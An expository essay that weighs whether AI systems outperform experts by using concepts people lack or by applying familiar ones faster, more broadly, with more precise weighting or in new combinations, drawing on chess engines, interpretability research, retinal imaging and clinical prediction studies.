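# Whether Superhuman Performance Comes from New Concepts or from Better Use of Familiar Ones

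## What counts as a new concept, and the ways a machine can outperform people

Computer programs outperform the best human experts at a growing number of tasks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) collects such cases and adds that many of these systems appear to use methods substantially unlike human ones. Such a program could draw distinctions people do not have. It could also use the distinctions people already have, but apply them faster or to more material, weigh them more precisely, or combine them in ways nobody has tried. The question is how much of superhuman performance each of these explains.

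The answer affects whether people can understand what a powerful system is doing. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They warned that if what strong neural networks learn bears no resemblance to human concepts, people will have only a restricted ability to understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions. One remedy would be to confine an AI system to concepts that people share, but this would cap its capability if exceeding people requires new concepts. If advantages such as speed and breadth are enough, the system may lose very little capability.

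### Concept, human vocabulary, superhuman performance

Here, a concept is a reusable distinction that groups situations together and helps with a task. One example from chess is the bishop pair, which a player has while they still have both the bishop that moves on light squares and the one that moves on dark squares. McGrath and colleagues represent it as a function that takes a position and returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if not. They count any function of the position as a concept, including graded ones such as mobility, which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.

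That definition is broad enough to include a function that returns 1 on a few hundred randomly chosen positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept more narrowly, as a "unit of knowledge" that must be useful for solving some task and contain no irrelevant information. They test a concept by teaching it to another learner and checking whether that learner does better, a test the random function would fail.

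A field's human vocabulary is the set of concepts its experts can state or point to. Pointing counts because a strong player may recognise a kind of position, and pick out other examples, without being able to define it. Chess players have written down more of their vocabulary than most experts. McGrath and colleagues took a large part of their list from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had coded ideas such as king safety and passed pawns, and wrote 116 more concepts, including forks and pins. Even a list like that covers only part of what grandmasters know, so a distinction's absence from it is weak evidence that the distinction is new.

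Superhuman performance means results better than those of the best human experts under stated conditions. Without those conditions, the term is ambiguous. Morris and colleagues' widely used scheme reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform everybody and places "virtuoso", the top one percent, a level below. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is classified as superhuman in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) but as a virtuoso in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), though both use that scheme. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out a deeper problem, which is that better tools make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. They therefore fix the standard to 2010 technology, requiring a general superintelligence to beat tens of thousands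 of well-coordinated experts who use that technology to work on one problem for ten years.

The choice of opponent also affects the question of whether a program wins by using new concepts. If a program beats a lone grandmaster only because it calculates faster, its margin should shrink against a team with a month for each move. The margin might shrink less if the program uses a distinction that nobody on the team knows.

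Chess strength is commonly measured by the Elo rating, which rises and falls with a player's results. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 0.64, 200 points 0.76, and 400 points 0.91. Ratings are comparable only within a pool of players who meet one another, so an engine's rating from matches against other engines cannot be compared directly with a grandmaster's.

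### Why novelty is a matter of length

No chess concept is new in the sense of being impossible to express in existing terms. A chess position is an arrangement of pieces on 64 squares plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, and AlphaZero receives it in roughly that form, as grids of zeros and ones, one grid for each kind of piece. Because the number of possible positions is finite, someone could define any yes-or-no distinction between them by listing every position to which it applies.

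The point holds beyond chess. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) argue against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people never really learn new concepts. They think human minds can probably express any computation. If so, a mind could in principle express any concept, and learning a concept must be something other than gaining the ability to express it.

Rule and Piantadosi treat possession of a concept as a matter of degree, which they illustrate with a family of word processors. All of them have a keyboard and so can produce any text, including *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice). With only the keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of that information. If the program also has an unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters, the user only has to choose the right one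 of 19! possible orders, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of roughly 4,850 sentences instead, the user supplies about 52,400 bits, and the program already holds about 91% of the information. (The paper prints 36,316 bits and 94% because it uses a natural logarithm where bits require base 2.) Rule and Piantadosi measure possession of a concept c in the same way, as T(c) − R(c), where T(c) is the total information that specifies the concept and R(c) is the part the learner must still take in from outside. If human vocabulary takes the place of the word processor, R(c) is the quantity of interest here, the description length of a machine's concept, meaning how much someone would have to say, in terms experts already have, to specify it.

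The bishop pair shows how much the result depends on the vocabulary. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* measures a concept by the length of the shortest formula that fits it, counting the feature symbols and the "and"s and "or"s that join them. Somebody who has the terms "light-squared bishop" and "dark-squared bishop" can join them with one "and", for a length of 3. If the vocabulary has only pieces and squares, the formula must list a bishop on each of the 32 light squares, joined by 31 "or"s, do the same for the dark squares, and join the two halves with an "and", for a length of 127.

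A theorem limits this dependence on vocabulary. As *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* notes, changing the description language changes the length of any concept's description by at most a fixed constant. In practice this limit helps little, because the constant is roughly the length of an explanation of one language's terms in the other. If a machine's terms take a million symbols to explain, the constant includes those million symbols.

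Some distinctions have no short definition. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 kinds of object, and there are 2^1024 ways to sort those into members and non-members. There are fewer than 2^100 definitions shorter than 100 binary digits, so almost none of the possible categories has a definition that short. It is much harder to tell whether any category without a short definition is useful. Most of them resemble the randomly drawn positions, and a category that helps with a task probably has some regularity that a shorter rule could capture.

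The length of a concept's definition is also a fair guide to how hard people find it to learn. Sigman (2004), in *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Jacob Feldman taught people categories of simple objects. "All the circles" is easier to learn than "small circles and big yellow objects", and Feldman found that the longer a category's shortest definition, the harder it was to learn. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) reports a similar preference for simple concepts in language models that learn categories from examples in their prompts, so the bias may not be unique to people.

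The measure is hard to compute because the work of finding a shortest formula grows exponentially with the number of properties. For anything complicated, the best definition anyone has found gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. A concept that seems to have no short definition may therefore have one that nobody has found yet.

### Three grades of novelty

Some useful distinctions missing from the human vocabulary are merely *unnamed*, meaning that they have a short definition but no word. The bishop pair was presumably one of these before chess players named it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which proposes that people coin words for machine concepts, argues that lacking a word still matters. Without "house", people would have to describe a house at every mention and could not build "houseboat" or "courthouse"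 from the word. But a machine limited to human concepts could spell out an unnamed distinction and use it, so it does not count as a new concept in the strict sense, which requires that no short definition exist.

An *unwieldy* concept has a definition, but one too long to be practical. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, even if only in a "long and cumbersome" way. People can still learn some unwieldy concepts, either through what psychologists call chunking or from examples, without a definition. To explain chunking, Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. It can't form a concept that needs six until it bundles them into two groups of three and names each group, and then it only has to combine the two names. Chunking also shrinks the bishop pair from 127 to 3. Schut and colleagues used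 examples when they tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

A concept is *unlearnable* if no intermediate terms and no set of examples would let a person apply it quickly enough to be useful. Convincing cases are hard to find. Hewitt and colleagues point to adversarial examples, inputs in which a tiny change, such as one meaningless word in a prompt, drastically alters a network's response. People have not learned to reason about these inputs, but the changes mostly produce mistakes, and a distinction that makes a system worse at its task is not a concept in the sense used here. A whole trained network is a better candidate. Its arithmetic can be inspected and exactly defines its evaluation of any position, yet nobody could carry it out during a game. But a whole network is hardly a single distinction, and a set of smaller, learnable concepts might account for most of its strength.

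Whether a concept is unwieldy or unlearnable also depends on the learner. A club player may never learn a concept that a world champion picks up from a dozen positions.

### Five sources of a machine's advantage

Most strong game programs combine an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead, with a search, which works through possible moves and replies and uses the scores to choose a move. In older engines, people wrote the evaluation function by hand from named concepts. In AlphaZero, a neural network produces both the score and a probability for each possible next move, and the search uses both.

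A machine that outperforms people may owe its advantage to any of five things:

- Speed and depth of search. Early chess engines used human knowledge and became superhuman by considering orders of magnitude more variations than any player could, according to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the AlphaZero study.
- Breadth of knowledge. A language model can take in several books within seconds and can memorise large parts of the internet, as Genewein and colleagues note, so it may hold the literature of a dozen fields that no single expert has read.
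- Precise weighting. Every strong player knows that an exposed king is worth something to the attacker, but a program may have a better estimate of how many pawns it is worth.
- Recombination. A system that searches for new uses of existing medicines may match a known drug to a known disease that nobody had thought to connect.
- New distinctions. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol startled experts, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it rested on a general pattern that people had not thought of.

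Only the last of these requires a new concept. Weighting doesn't, because a list of exact numbers adds little to the length of a description. Suppose an evaluation function sums 100 named concepts and stores each weight in ten binary digits. The weights come to 1,000 bits, about as much as two lines of ordinary text. McGrath and colleagues illustrate how weights can change while concepts stay fixed. They predicted AlphaZero's score for a position from a set of human concepts at successive stages of its training, and found that material dominated early on, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. The border between a new weighting and a new concept is not sharp, though. If the right weight for king safety depends on the pawn structure, and that dependence has exceptions, which have their own exceptions, the description grows until it might as well count as a new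 concept.

Schut and colleagues name a similar set of three sources: computational power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. Search falls under computational power, and weighting and recombination fit best under new reasoning over existing knowledge. Schut and colleagues call the last two sources together "superhuman knowledge," so evidence of it does not show whether a machine drew a new distinction or combined old ones in a new way.

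More computing power by itself favours the sources of superhuman performance that need no new concepts. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems, such as processing speed, working memory, exact copying and shared experience, that all grow with better hardware. They also relay a counterargument from Neil Lawrence. People communicate slowly, Lawrence argues, which forces them to form coarse abstractions to predict, plan and talk to one another. A machine with far faster input and output may not need those abstractions, and may form quite different ones.

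### Reading concepts off a network

To find out which concepts a neural network has, researchers look at its representation, the pattern of internal values that encodes an input. AlphaZero's network passes a chess position through twenty blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 values. Researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple model that estimates a named concept, such as mobility, from these values. The probe multiplies each value by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get its estimate. For a yes-or-no concept, a further step turns the total into a probability. Researchers then test the probe on positions that were not in its training data.

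McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw board and on random targets for comparison. The raw-board control is important because a network cannot add information about a position that isn't already in the pieces and squares. It can, however, rearrange that information so that a very simple probe can recover it. In the terms used above, a layer from which one weighted sum recovers mobility is a vocabulary in which mobility has a short definition.

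Probes detect only the concepts that somebody thought to look for, so they can find human concepts in a machine but cannot, on their own, find concepts that people lack. McGrath and colleagues also caution that their probes measure correlation. A probe may detect king safety in a network that doesn't use it to choose moves.

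## The view that exceeding people requires distinctions they lack

A network could rely on many distinctions that probing would never find. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures this possibility as two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have (H) and one for the concepts machines have (M). In a workshop talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) called the part of M outside H a potentially huge space "that only machines know". She placed AlphaGo's 37th move there, along with the unexpected AI behaviour that people are least prepared for. She said Go players can perhaps explain the move in hindsight with pages of detail, but don't know how to generalise it. The idea behind the move would then be unwieldy in the sense above, though not necessarily unlearnable.

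The circles could also stand for two cultures. Kim's example is the Korean word "Jeong", a fondness somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and has to grow over time. The definition is short, but she thinks a listener would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand the word properly. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they do not share even basics such as having families and wanting to survive.

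### From different concepts to necessary ones

A machine could have concepts that people lack without needing them to outperform people. Hewitt and colleagues, including Kim, come closest to arguing that it would need them when they answer the objection that larger models should eventually close the gap between M and H. The objection points out that the overlap has grown quickly, from models that could barely write a coherent paragraph to models that write poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could seem to narrow only while machines were approaching human level. Superhuman machines will probably "widen" it, because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't."

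The definition of superhuman performance doesn't establish that a system needs concepts people lack. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers faster than any person, and it uses no arithmetical concept unfamiliar to them. People may be unable to do something because they lack speed, memory or practice, so the argument needs a further reason to attribute the gap to missing concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, and expect close inspection to reveal differences even where the two seem to overlap. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new word for such a unit, because the familiar one encourages researchers to assume that the machine draws the same distinction people do. If they are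 right, a probe that finds "king safety" in a network may be detecting something that only resembles the human concept.

Their experiments, however, found little that was unfamiliar to people. To learn what Google's language model Gemma counts as a good answer, they had the model score its own answers and trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote effusively. Asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe. The two kinds of answer averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on the model's own scoring. Ordinary English can describe this preference for effusive recipes over refusals.

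*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's post about this work and its sequel, reports a stranger result. The researchers trained a new word on terse, single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked for "a lack answer", the model wrote a clipped recipe with a few words per sentence, terser than what it wrote when asked for a single sentence. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the word in a similar way. No English speaker would choose "lack" as the label, but the distinction between clipped and full answers is familiar.

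Kim also cites the failure of earlier tools as evidence. For years, researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the network's answer. In 2018, she and her colleagues found that maps from a trained network looked virtually the same as maps from a network whose weights they had randomised. Later they proved that a popular class of these methods can do no better than guessing on questions such as whether a prediction rises when some feature increases. Kim attributes these failures to pretending that M equals H. But she also said in her talk that once researchers decide exactly what they want to know, they can find out by altering the input slightly many times and watching the output. That method requires no new concepts, so the failure of saliency maps may be due more to the maps than to the networks.

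### When machine concepts should become strange

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, has a hypothesis about when models should start using concepts that people lack. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes it as a curve of how interpretable models are as they become more powerful. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand because anyone can read their coefficients. Somewhat larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. With more power, models become easier to interpret again. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reach roughly human level, after which they would move to concepts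 that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

Hubinger warned that this was his own reading of Olah, but Olah commented that the post was "pretty accurate." The rising part of the curve is based on experience with image classifiers. Daniel Filan, another commenter, doubted even this part. He argued that nobody knew how the classifiers constructed their seemingly human concepts, and that an image built to activate one unit as strongly as possible may not look like anything recognizable.

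The falling part of the curve is conjecture. When a commenter asked Olah where he would place AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, he said he could offer only "wild speculation", but that it must have abstractions that human players don't. He added that the same is true of ordinary image classifiers until someone studies them, and that he had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart.

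On the falling side, Olah expects machine concepts to become harder and harder to grasp, though they would be very useful to anyone who learned them. In the terms used above, they would become increasingly unwieldy, and perhaps unlearnable at the far end. A system limited to today's human vocabulary would then lose some capability, but people could recover part of it by learning the new concepts. Hubinger thinks the fall may result only from assuming that an unaided person does the interpreting, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

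Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar pattern in *Why AI risk might be solved*, but expects the fall to come later. He guesses that sufficiently intelligent systems will find better concepts that are alien to people, but that systems ten times as intelligent as people will probably still use concepts people can understand. Shah gives no scale for measuring "ten times". If he is roughly right, though, a wide range of superhuman performance doesn't require alien concepts.

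### The record of built-in human knowledge

The history of AI research also seems to support the view. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build human knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and then stops helping, and general methods that can use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, overtake it. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, speech programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Early vision researchers thought in terms of edges and cylinders, but modern networks perform far better with little built in beyond the idea that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

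Sutton wants AI agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that "contain what we have discovered". He also thinks researchers should stop looking for simple accounts of what minds contain, because the complexity is "endless". If he is right, no short list of named concepts could describe what a strong system knows.

Most of Sutton's evidence concerns what programmers put into a system, but a system that starts without human concepts can still arrive at them. McGrath and colleagues recovered many named chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. Sutton's own first example also suggests that a machine can gain a great deal from computation without new concepts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive, deep search, and researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess complained that this was not how people played. Sutton's cases do show that hand-built knowledge reaches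 a plateau, but that may be because people are poor at writing down and weighting what they know.

### Yudkowsky's claim of alien thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He thought that whatever went on inside GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was very likely "incredibly alien", and that people would not understand it even if they could see past the billions of numbers that make up the network.

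GPT-3 was worse than a competent person at most tasks. If Yudkowsky was right about it, such systems have alien concepts because of how they are built, whether or not they outperform anyone. His claim therefore gives no reason to think that alien concepts are the source of a machine's advantage.

Another of his arguments does concern superiority. He says that someone in the thirteenth century who saw the full design of an air conditioner would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine exploits laws of physics that nobody knew. For the same reason, he expects a superintelligence to produce plans that people cannot follow. The example shows that people can lack something decisive, but here they lacked a few facts that can be stated briefly in words they already had. A liquid takes up heat as it boils, and squeezing the vapour turns it back into liquid and releases the heat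 somewhere else. Teachers now explain this in a lesson. A strategy can baffle people because they don't know some fact, even if every concept in it is familiar.

Yudkowsky also argues that words "only trace our real thoughts", so training a system on what people say would leave out much of what they think. Limiting an AI system to the concepts people have written down would therefore be stricter than limiting it to all the concepts they use, and could keep it below the level of the best experts.

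Yudkowsky later drew the boundary more narrowly, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He expects much overlap between human and AI concepts for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and least in concepts that depend on the system's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, and a system that never experiences effort may have no such notion. It might instead sort problems by which method solves them. Wentworth agrees that an AI system would not use such a concept internally as people do, but questions how much depends on it. On this narrower version, restricting a system to human concepts should reduce its performance little in chemistry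 and more in planning.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post argues more directly that new distinctions are necessary. Predictions made with the categories people use have some error. The commenter claims that a system with much lower error must use different categories, and that any set of categories with low enough error will be very different from the human one. Part of this argument can be made precise.

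### What a fixed description costs

Suppose someone must choose an action a in a situation x but sees only a description d(x), such as a list of the named concepts that apply. Let u(a, x) be the value of taking action a in situation x. Anyone who acts on the description has to do the same thing in every situation that shares it. The best they can do is to choose, for each description, the action with the highest average value over those situations. Call that action r(d). Somebody who could tell all situations apart would instead take the best action in each one, so the cost of relying on the description is

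loss = average over x of [ (highest u(a, x) for any action a) − u(r(d(x)), x) ]

The difference in brackets is never negative, because no action is better than the best one. Its average is therefore zero only if the difference is zero in every situation that occurs. This means that relying on the description loses nothing only if, for each description, a single action is best in all the situations that share it. For example, a chess player who treats two positions as the same loses nothing if the same move is best in both.

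By the same reasoning, adding a distinction cannot lower the best score available to a player, because the player can ignore it. The distinction splits some groups of situations into smaller ones, and it raises the best score only if the split separates situations that call for different actions.

Suppose the task is to predict whether an outcome will occur in each of 1,000 cases. There are two yes-or-no cues, A and B, and each of their four combinations appears in 250 cases.

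| Cues present | Cases | Outcome occurs | Right when following A | Right under the best rule on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 250 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| A only | 250 | 75 | 75 | 175 |
| B only | 250 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Neither | 250 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 700 | 800 |

Someone who predicts the outcome whenever A is present is right 700 times. The best rule that uses both cues predicts it only when A and B are both present, and is right 800 times. B helps only when A is present, because without A the best prediction is "no" whether or not B is present.

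No rule that uses only A and B can score more than 800. Suppose somebody finds a further distinction, C, that marks exactly 100 of the 200 cases the best rule gets wrong. Reversing the prediction in those cases raises the score to 900. The commenter is right in the sense that this gain is impossible without a distinction beyond A and B.

The example proves that a limit exists, but not that people are near it. If the best experts follow A and score 700, a machine that scores 800 is superhuman, even though the experts already have both of the cues it uses. They had never noticed that A without B seldom leads to the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "quality superintelligence", a mind far better than a human one and not merely faster, could gain its advantage this way as well as by finding C.

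C counts as a new concept only if it carries over to new cases and has no short definition in the experts' terms. It could instead be something experts know well but never thought to check, such as whether a patient takes a certain medicine, in which case the gain to 900 comes from recombining familiar concepts. It could also be a bare list of the 100 cases, which would not help with the next 1,000. C may not exist at all. If the remaining outcomes depend on chance, 800 is the most anyone can expect to score.

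The result is also hard to apply to a real field. Pieces and squares already describe a chess position completely, so a player who could use descriptions of any length would lose nothing by using only those terms. Even the 116 concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote could, if each were yes-or-no, distinguish up to 2^116 kinds of position, or about 8 × 10^34. Nobody could learn the best move for each kind, so people run out of capacity to learn and apply rules long before they run out of distinctions.

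The claim that exceeding people requires new concepts therefore needs a more specific premise, that the best experts already play, diagnose or predict almost as well as any rule of manageable length in their own concepts allows. This could be true in one field and false in another, so each field needs its own evidence.

### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

One of the strongest empirical cases for the view comes from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network to predict risk factors for heart disease from these photographs. It could estimate age and blood pressure, and it could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given a random man's photograph and a random woman's, it would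 rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites experiments in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling sex from such photographs.

Sex is a familiar concept, so if the network has a new one, it lies in the features that connect a photograph to the patient's sex. Researchers first looked for these features with maps of the regions that affect a network's answer. Poplin and colleagues' maps highlighted blood vessels for several of the risk factors. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that other regions seemed to matter in later sex classifiers, the fovea in one and the optic disc in another. Such maps show at most where the signal is, and Kim's results on saliency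 maps give reason to doubt even that. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) concludes that identifying the important factors "proved impossible", and compares the problem to that of professional chess and Go players who have to work out for themselves why a program's move is good.

Other researchers started from features that ophthalmologists can already name and measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes a model that predicts sex from a weighted sum of the angles of the retinal vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc, and the colour around it. In young adults, it reached an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas had a more oval disc, more green and blue in their colour, and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea. These named features account for a good part of the signal, although the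 score is well below the networks' 0.93 to 0.97, and the groups of patients differ too much for an exact comparison. The remainder could come from a distinction that ophthalmologists lack, from other named features, from better ways of combining the ones in the model, or from patterns too faint for people to see, which image classifiers also use.

Another approach shows people the signal without first putting it into words. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes how Lang and colleagues (2024) combined a classifier with an image generator called StylEx, which finds and displays the visual attributes that most affect the classifier's answer. Experts then propose explanations for what they see. If an ophthalmologist could learn to recognise an attribute from such pictures, it would become a distinction people can draw, even without a name. The method can't establish what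 causes a difference, and the attributes it finds may reflect biases in how the photographs were collected.

The signal is also weaker than the first result suggested. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter about another group's search for cues that people can use, noted that nobody had yet replicated the original AUC of 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported an AUC of 0.93. Their network's accuracy was about 86.5% on photographs from the collection it had learned from, but only 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on 135,667 photographs from a varied clinical population and reached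 an AUC of 0.80, about the level of the named features in young adults. Their AUC rose to 0.90 when they used three-dimensional scans of the retina's layers instead of photographs, so the kind of image available can matter as much as how a network uses it.

The human side of the comparison is weak too. Ophthalmologists already know a patient's sex from the medical record, so they have had no reason to learn to see it in a photograph and no feedback to learn from. When people perform at chance on a task they have never practised, that is little evidence of what their concepts allow. In the worked example, it would be like comparing a machine with someone who had never looked at A or B. A fairer test would have ophthalmologists practise using the shape of the disc, the colour around it and the course of the vessels, tell them after each photograph whether they were right, and measure how much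 of the networks' lead remained.

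## The view that speed, breadth, weighting and recombination are enough

On the opposing view, most superhuman performance comes from better use of familiar concepts. Machines beat experts because they work faster, know more, weigh evidence more exactly and try more combinations, all with distinctions that people already have or could easily learn. For example, an ophthalmologist who learned to tell a patient's sex from the shape of the optic disc would be making better use of a concept already in the textbooks. The case for this view is partly theoretical and partly based on seventy years of studies comparing experts with simple formulas, which mainly provide evidence about weighting.

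### Faster minds and more of them

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two kinds of superior mind besides the quality superintelligence mentioned above. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing organisation or system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, adding minds or organising them better improves a collective superintelligence.

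*From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's simplest example of speed, a computer copy of a human brain, called an emulation. If it ran ten thousand times faster than the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The emulation starts with exactly the same concepts as the person it copies, but it would still outperform every living expert wherever the expert is limited by time.

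With a thousand years to think, though, the emulation would presumably form concepts that nobody else had, as people came up with probability, energy and the gene in the last thousand years. People could probably learn these concepts, since a copy of a human mind formed them. The emulation therefore gives only limited support to the claim that today's concepts are enough for superhuman performance, and much better support to the weaker claim that concepts people could learn are enough.

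### Splitting hard reasoning into small steps

Collective superintelligence works best on problems that split into parts many minds can work on at once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2016 that hard reasoning in general may split this way. In his thought experiment, *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that can answer smaller questions. The machine answers each one exactly as the same person would with the machine's help. This produces a tree of copies of one person, each working briefly on a small piece of the problem. If all good reasoning splits into steps this small, a large enough tree can match it without any copy using a concept that the person lacks.

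Such a tree grows quickly. If each copy works for 15 minutes and asks ten smaller questions, a tree with five levels below the first person takes 111,111 sittings, or about 14 years of full-time work. Copies on the same level can work at the same time, so the answer could arrive in about an hour and a half. A sixth level would add another 15 minutes and bring the total to about 139 years of work.

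Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried a version of the idea on neural networks in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. In one of their five tasks, a network had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. One can first ask where the item is after half of the shuffles, then where an item starting from there would be after the other half, and split each of these questions in the same way. Networks that learned from such breakdowns solved all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown compared with networks that learned from the correct answers.

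The researchers had chosen tasks that they already knew how to split. Search in a chess engine is also easy to split, but many skills may not be. Each copy in Christiano's tree has to put its questions and answers into words, so if a radiologist recognises a tumour by a look they can't describe, that knowledge can't be passed up the tree. What someone learned from ten years of scans would also be hard to pass on in a 15-minute sitting. The argument is stronger for reasoning that people can already write down than for recognition, where new distinctions seem most likely.

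### Whether any explanation is out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any other being could explain. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can follow a program's steps too. Deutsch concludes that other minds may have more speed or memory than people, but not a kind of understanding that is closed to people. People can also use tools to extend their own speed and memory. If he is right, people could in principle learn any concept a machine uses, even an unwieldy one, and the distinction between a quality superintelligence and a very fast mind becomes less clear.

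A person can follow a program's steps without understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with an imagined man who answers questions in Chinese well by following rules, without understanding any of the language. Someone who worked through a network's arithmetic by hand would likewise get its answer without learning what distinction it had drawn. Deutsch could reply that his claim is about explanations, and that if there is an explanation of why the network succeeds, people can find and understand it. But his argument sets no limit on how long that would take. If a concept took ten lifetimes to learn, no living expert could use it, so a machine could have such concepts even if Deutsch's claim is true.

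### How combinations outrun what people can try

In the economist Martin Weitzman's model (*Recombinant Growth*, 1998), new ideas come from combining old ones, much as better plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. Each useful combination joins the stock of ideas and can itself be combined, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas.

Even a fixed stock of ideas offers more combinations than people could try. A field with 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and about 41 billion sets of four. If 1,000 researchers each tried ten combinations every working day, they would try all the pairs in 50 working days, the sets of three in about 66 years and the sets of four in more than 16,000 years. About 35 bits are enough to identify one set of four to anyone who already has the 1,000 concepts, which is less than it takes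 to store a five-letter word as ordinary computer text. A machine could therefore find a combination that no human field would ever have reached, but one that can be described in one line.

We can't tell from the count how many combinations are good. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth may be people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones. A machine has the same problem unless it can test each combination with little computation, as it can when checking a mathematical proof. Otherwise it needs to judge which combinations are promising, and that judgment could depend on a distinction that people lack.

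### A formula that imitates the clinician

Researchers have studied weighting longer than the other sources of advantage. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did at least as well. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could also beat a clinician if it was derived entirely from that clinician's own judgments.

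The clinicians had to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Meehl had collected 11 scores and a clear diagnosis for each of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who varied in experience and training, rated every set of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to reproducing that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to choose the weights, so the formula could only imitate the psychologist.

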